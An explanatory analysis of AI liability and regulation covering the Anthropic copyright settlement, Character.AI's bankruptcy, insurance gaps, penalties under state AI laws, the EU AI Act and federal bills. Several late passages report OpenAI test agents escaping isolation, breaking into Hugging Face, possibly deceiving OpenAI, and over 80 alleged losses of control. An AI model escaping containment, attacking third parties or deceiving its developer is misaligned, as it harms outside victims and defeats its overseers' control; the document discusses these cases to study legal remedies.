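The evidence was also unusually clear, because lists of the pirated files showed which books Anthropic had downloaded. The authors' lawyers could match those titles to copyright records to identify the class, and nobody had to investigate why a particular reader had acted as they did. The chatbot injury cases have none of these advantages, because each family must prove its own loss and what caused it. The proposed class action over children's data would look more like the authors' case if the plaintiffs could rely on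 a fixed sum per child.

Anthropic's settlement payment far exceeded the cost of obeying the law, which made it a strong deterrent by that measure. At an assumed $20 each, Anthropic could have bought one copy of every book in the settlement for less than $10 million. Even 7 million books would have cost $140 million at that price, less than a tenth of what it paid. But the settlement was under 1% of Anthropic's $183 billion valuation in September 2025, so the company could afford it.

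### What happened to Character.AI

Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. In August 2024, Google hired the company's founders and reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license its technology and buy out its investors. Garcia sued two months later, after much of the company's value had gone to its shareholders.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) attributes the bankruptcy to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement."

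A company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the Character.AI app with a bid of just over $32 million, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay another $20 million for a license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Both deals need bankruptcy court approval, and the court has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

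Bankruptcy automatically halts most lawsuits against a company. People with injury claims join the other creditors and usually rank behind lenders with collateral and the lawyers handling the bankruptcy. Character.AI asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge agrees, injured users will generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds rather than from the new owner.

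Suppose $40 million remains for ordinary creditors, the company owes them $50 million, and injured users have valid claims worth another $150 million. Everyone would get 20 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $10 million claim would receive $2 million. Without the injury claims, the other creditors would get 80 cents. The halt generally does not protect other defendants, so it matters a great deal whether families can also sue Google.

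States can usually continue lawsuits that protect the public, but they cannot collect penalties outside the bankruptcy. On October 14, 40 attorneys general also asked the court to protect users' chats in any sale (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Garcia had warned the Senate in 2025 that a chatbot's memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025). The attorneys general also feared that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's voluntary limits on minors' use (Illinois Attorney General, 2026).

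Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reported that the draft sale contract contained none of the nine conditions the states had asked for. By November, 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of the chats. Character.AI replies that it is not selling data to a data buyer, because the chats will stay with the app so that people can keep using it. It also says that the new owner will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. That answers the states' most serious objection if the company has correctly identified who is under 18. Adults have less protection. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that the privacy promises in the sale agreement that Smirks and Pangs signed in November would end when the sale closed.

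### Harms larger than a developer's assets

Character.AI's bankruptcy illustrates the judgment-proof problem, which the economist Steven Shavell described in a 1986 article of that name. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent harms that would cost more than that.

Suppose a $2 million safety measure would cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent $5 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But a developer with $50 million in assets can lose no more than that, so the measure would reduce its own expected loss by only $250,000, and it would rather take the risk. Even if the law made developers pay for every disaster they caused, only a developer with more than $400 million in assets would have a financial reason to buy the measure.

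Shavell showed that a negligence rule can work better here. If a developer that buys the measure owes nothing, buying it eliminates the developer's 1% risk of losing its assets, rather than halving it. The measure is then worth buying for any developer with more than $200 million in assets. So although strict product liability makes it easier for victims to win, it may give a poorly funded developer less reason to be careful. But a negligence rule requires courts to judge which precautions were reasonable, which is hard for a new technology.

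OpenAI could pay for thousands of wrongful-death verdicts, but even a developer that large could not pay for an AI-caused disaster that did trillions of dollars of damage. The threat of bankruptcy still gives such a company a strong reason to avoid disasters, but no more reason to prevent a $5 trillion disaster than a $1 trillion one.

### Why insurance may not fill the gap

Liability insurance could help, because an insurer can pay victims more than the developer owns and charge careless developers higher premiums. But a company with few assets has little reason to buy much coverage, since most of the benefit goes to its victims. Shavell found that compulsory insurance gives companies good incentives if insurers can observe how careful they are, but can make them less careful if insurers cannot.

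Insurers have been moving to limit their coverage of AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

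Insurers are cautious partly because AI failures can happen to many customers at once. Accidents among 10,000 insured drivers are mostly independent, but a flaw in one AI model could lead 10,000 insured businesses that use it to file claims in the same week. Insurers also have few past losses from which to calculate premiums.

An insurance exclusion may improve deterrence for a rich developer, because the company has to pay for the harm itself, but for a developer like Character.AI it mostly means that victims go unpaid. Compulsory insurance would help those victims only if insurers would sell it, and they would probably cap coverage well below the cost of the worst disasters.

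## Would the penalties in AI-specific laws change a developer's incentives?

The fines in state AI laws are too small to change how a leading developer behaves. The disclosures these laws require may matter more, because they give enforcers specific promises to check. The European Union can impose much larger fines. Three proposals in the US Congress would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by early December 2026.

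### Four laws compared

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Their main duties and fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Colorado's law covers software that helps make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT.

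| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Who enforces | Private right of action | Date of effect | Cases so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | $1m per violation | Attorney general | Only for whistleblowers | January 2026 | None announced |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | $1m, then $3m for later violations | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services | None | January 2027 | Not yet in force |
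| Colorado SB 26-189 | Tell people about automated decisions; explain bad outcomes; keep records | $20,000 per violation | Attorney general | None | January 2027 | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document models; for the most powerful, also reduce risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15m, whichever is higher | European Commission | None in the Act itself | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | None announced |

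California's framework must address catastrophic risk, which *California SB 53* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review. New York gives developers 72 hours to report.

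All three states weakened their laws before they took effect. California dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York cut its maximum fines by 90%, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

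Colorado went furthest, repealing its 2024 AI law in May 2026 and passing a narrower one. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, EPIC objects that the state removed the duty to take care to avoid discrimination, along with impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. Companies also get a conditional 60-day period to fix violations, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026).

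### Five minutes of revenue

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion in July 2026. At that rate, the two companies together take in $1 million about every five minutes, and New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation equals about 16 minutes of their combined revenue.

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue has promised two more weeks of safety tests before each launch, and skipping them would bring in an extra $100 million in profit. Even if California were certain to impose its maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, the company would lose only 1% of that extra profit. The state would have to count more than 100 violations to make skipping the tests unprofitable. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* ties the fine to the severity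 of the violation but doesn't explain how to count violations.

The EU's maximum fine for the same developer would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. Even a 10% chance of paying that would outweigh the gain. But Google's 2026 fines under the Digital Markets Act were about 2.5% of the legal maximum. At that rate, the developer would pay about $38 million.

The EU limit also depends on revenue in the previous financial year, which can be much lower than current revenue for a fast-growing company. If this developer had taken in $15 billion the year before, the maximum fine would be $450 million.

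Colorado's fines could add up to the largest in the United States, although the amount per violation looks like the smallest. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) notes that the state treats violations as deceptive trade practices, and its consumer law counts each affected consumer separately. If a company's hiring software rejected 10,000 people without the required notice, the maximum fine would be $200 million. But such a fine is unlikely because companies have a chance to fix violations, and the employer, rather than the developer, might have to pay it.

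### Promises that an enforcer can test

Before SB 53, a developer could keep its safety rules private or drop them without telling anyone. Now a large developer has to publish its rules, and California can fine it for breaking them even if nobody was hurt.

The first public dispute came in February 2026, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that the model's hacking abilities were strong enough to require extra safeguards under the framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied breaking the law. The company read its framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods.

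Because each company writes its own framework, it can protect itself by writing vaguely. It can also change a promise that has become inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. In New York, the Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If those rules specify what a framework must contain, developers will have less room for vague promises.

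Incident reports also create a record of what a developer knew and when. A state could use that record to prove deception under its ordinary consumer law, where the total fine may be much larger.

But in California, a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in therefore may not have qualified, unless OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. This may be one reason the California Attorney General sued OpenAI under unfair-competition and nuisance law instead.

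The definition could greatly change the fine. California alleges more than 80 losses of control. If all of them had been reportable and OpenAI had reported none, the maximum fine under SB 53 would be at least $80 million. Counting the same incidents under the Unfair Competition Law gives only about $200,000 per defendant.

### What the federal proposals would add

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the three main federal proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

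| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who tests models | What a developer needs before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised in November | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organizations | No federal approval and no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organizations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Tests showing that the model meets government standards |

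The SAFE draft is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. It has the most ambitious liability rule, which would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

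The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says the first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only if the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

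A company that defied an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violation would be a crime. For the developer with $50 billion in revenue, $10 million is about 7% of a day's revenue. The July bill's ordinary penalty of $1 million a day would be less than 1%, so a company could treat it as a small tax. A 2025 Senate bill set its minimum penalty at the same amount, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The threat of prosecution or of losing access to the market would probably matter more than the fines.

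These powers also need a capable regulator. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* raises doubts about whether the July bill did enough to set one up.

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and members would have to reintroduce any unfinished bill in the next one.

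### Attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state AI laws by statute but has not yet agreed on one. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried instead to limit state AI laws through a December 2025 executive order, which named Colorado's law, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Elon Musk's xAI later sued Colorado, arguing that its law was unconstitutional, and the federal government joined the suit. Colorado replaced the law before it took effect. The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy is another attempt to limit what states can require.

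In Congress, supporters of preemption began offering federal safety rules in exchange for overriding state laws. A June 2026 draft by Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte combined such rules with a three-year preemption of state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). A Senate draft in September would have let the federal government block models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

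The November and December proposals no longer included this exchange. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, calls the SAFE proposal "a floor – not a ceiling."

The industry still wants a single set of rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) covers its argument, and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), from the same publication, covers the opposition. One rulebook would spare developers conflicting requirements for the same model. But California's and New York's laws are very similar, so developers face less conflict than one might expect from the number of state laws. And if Congress replaced the state laws with a weak federal one, the states could not fill the gap.

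Preemption could also preserve the states' most useful tool, which is their laws that apply to businesses generally. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, but it kept those general laws in place, so California could probably still have sued OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law.

### Larger fines and honest reporting

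Lawmakers could make fines large enough to deter by basing them on a share of revenue, as the EU does, or on the cost of the model. A California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, or up to $200 million for a $2 billion training run.

However, fines that are too large could discourage companies from reporting problems. Suppose a developer discovers an incident that nobody else knows about. Reporting it would cost $50 million in lost sales and legal fees. If the developer stays silent, there is a 20% chance that the incident comes out anyway, and it then loses the $50 million and pays a fine for hiding the incident. Reporting is cheaper on average only if that fine exceeds $200 million.

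If a whistleblower rule raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a fine of more than $50 million would be enough. SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue a company that violates their rights and recover their legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

Confidential reports would help even more. If confidentiality cut the cost of reporting to $5 million, the developer would have a reason to report even without a fine, because staying silent has an expected cost of $10 million. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, which should encourage developers to be candid but also keeps victims and researchers from learning about problems. US aviation regulators go further and generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. AI law could similarly reserve its heaviest fines for concealment.

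Larger fines don't have to threaten small developers. Fines set as a percentage of revenue scale with the size of the company, and California's revenue threshold exempts most startups from fines. But a company with little revenue can still build a dangerous model. The July version of the FRONTIER Act partly addressed this by applying its middle tier of duties to companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

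### Private suits and strict liability

All four laws depend on officials to enforce their main duties. If California's attorney general decides not to fine a developer, nobody else can collect the penalty. A private right of action would let people sue without waiting for officials to act, and might bring in plaintiffs' lawyers with more time for a complicated case.

A private right to sue would also make each framework riskier to publish. Thousands of users could sue over one broken promise even if it had not harmed them, and developers would respond by promising as little as possible. Allowing only people who suffered an actual injury to sue would reduce that problem. Victims can already sue for negligence, and they may be able to use a broken framework as evidence that the company was careless.

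Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness. This might help victims such as Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI for the test, could not inspect the agents and had no say in how OpenAI isolated them. If the SAFE draft's rule applied without proof of fault, Hugging Face would only have to show that OpenAI's agents broke in and what the attack cost. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also treats liability for severe harms as an important backstop for other rules.

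The objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay even after taking every reasonable precaution, which could discourage useful products. Small companies might also struggle to insure themselves against such claims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, extends strict liability to defective software, including AI, and will soon provide some evidence on these effects.

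### Approval before release

Requiring approval works even when a company could never pay for the harm, because the government can block the model before it is released. It also gives developers a strong financial incentive to do safety tests early and well. If a new model would add 10% to the $50 billion developer's annual revenue, each month of delay would cost it about $417 million in sales, more than 400 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

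Something like this already exists informally. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and the Trump administration cleared a broader launch in July 2026. The review is officially voluntary. Five Democratic senators criticized the administration's oversight as unpredictable and its standards as opaque, according to Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office (*Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A statute could at least set out the standards and give a rejected developer a right to appeal.

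A formal system would still leave room for political favoritism, because the Commerce Secretary answers to the President. It could also protect the largest companies, since they can most easily pay for the tests and withstand the delay. And a slow regulator could hold back safe, beneficial models.

The opposite danger is an approval process that cannot stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology criticized a proposed system in which the government would test models before release but could not block them, and developers could go ahead if the tests missed a deadline. It suggested that, with only about five leading developers, having the government test models could be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors. Companies may also push for weaker rules. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that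 a draft bill Anthropic had circulated might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was testing experimental models. The SAFE draft comes closer to covering this case, because it would require tests before a company uses a model internally. But a capable model could escape during those tests too, so the law would also need rules on how companies isolate the models they test.
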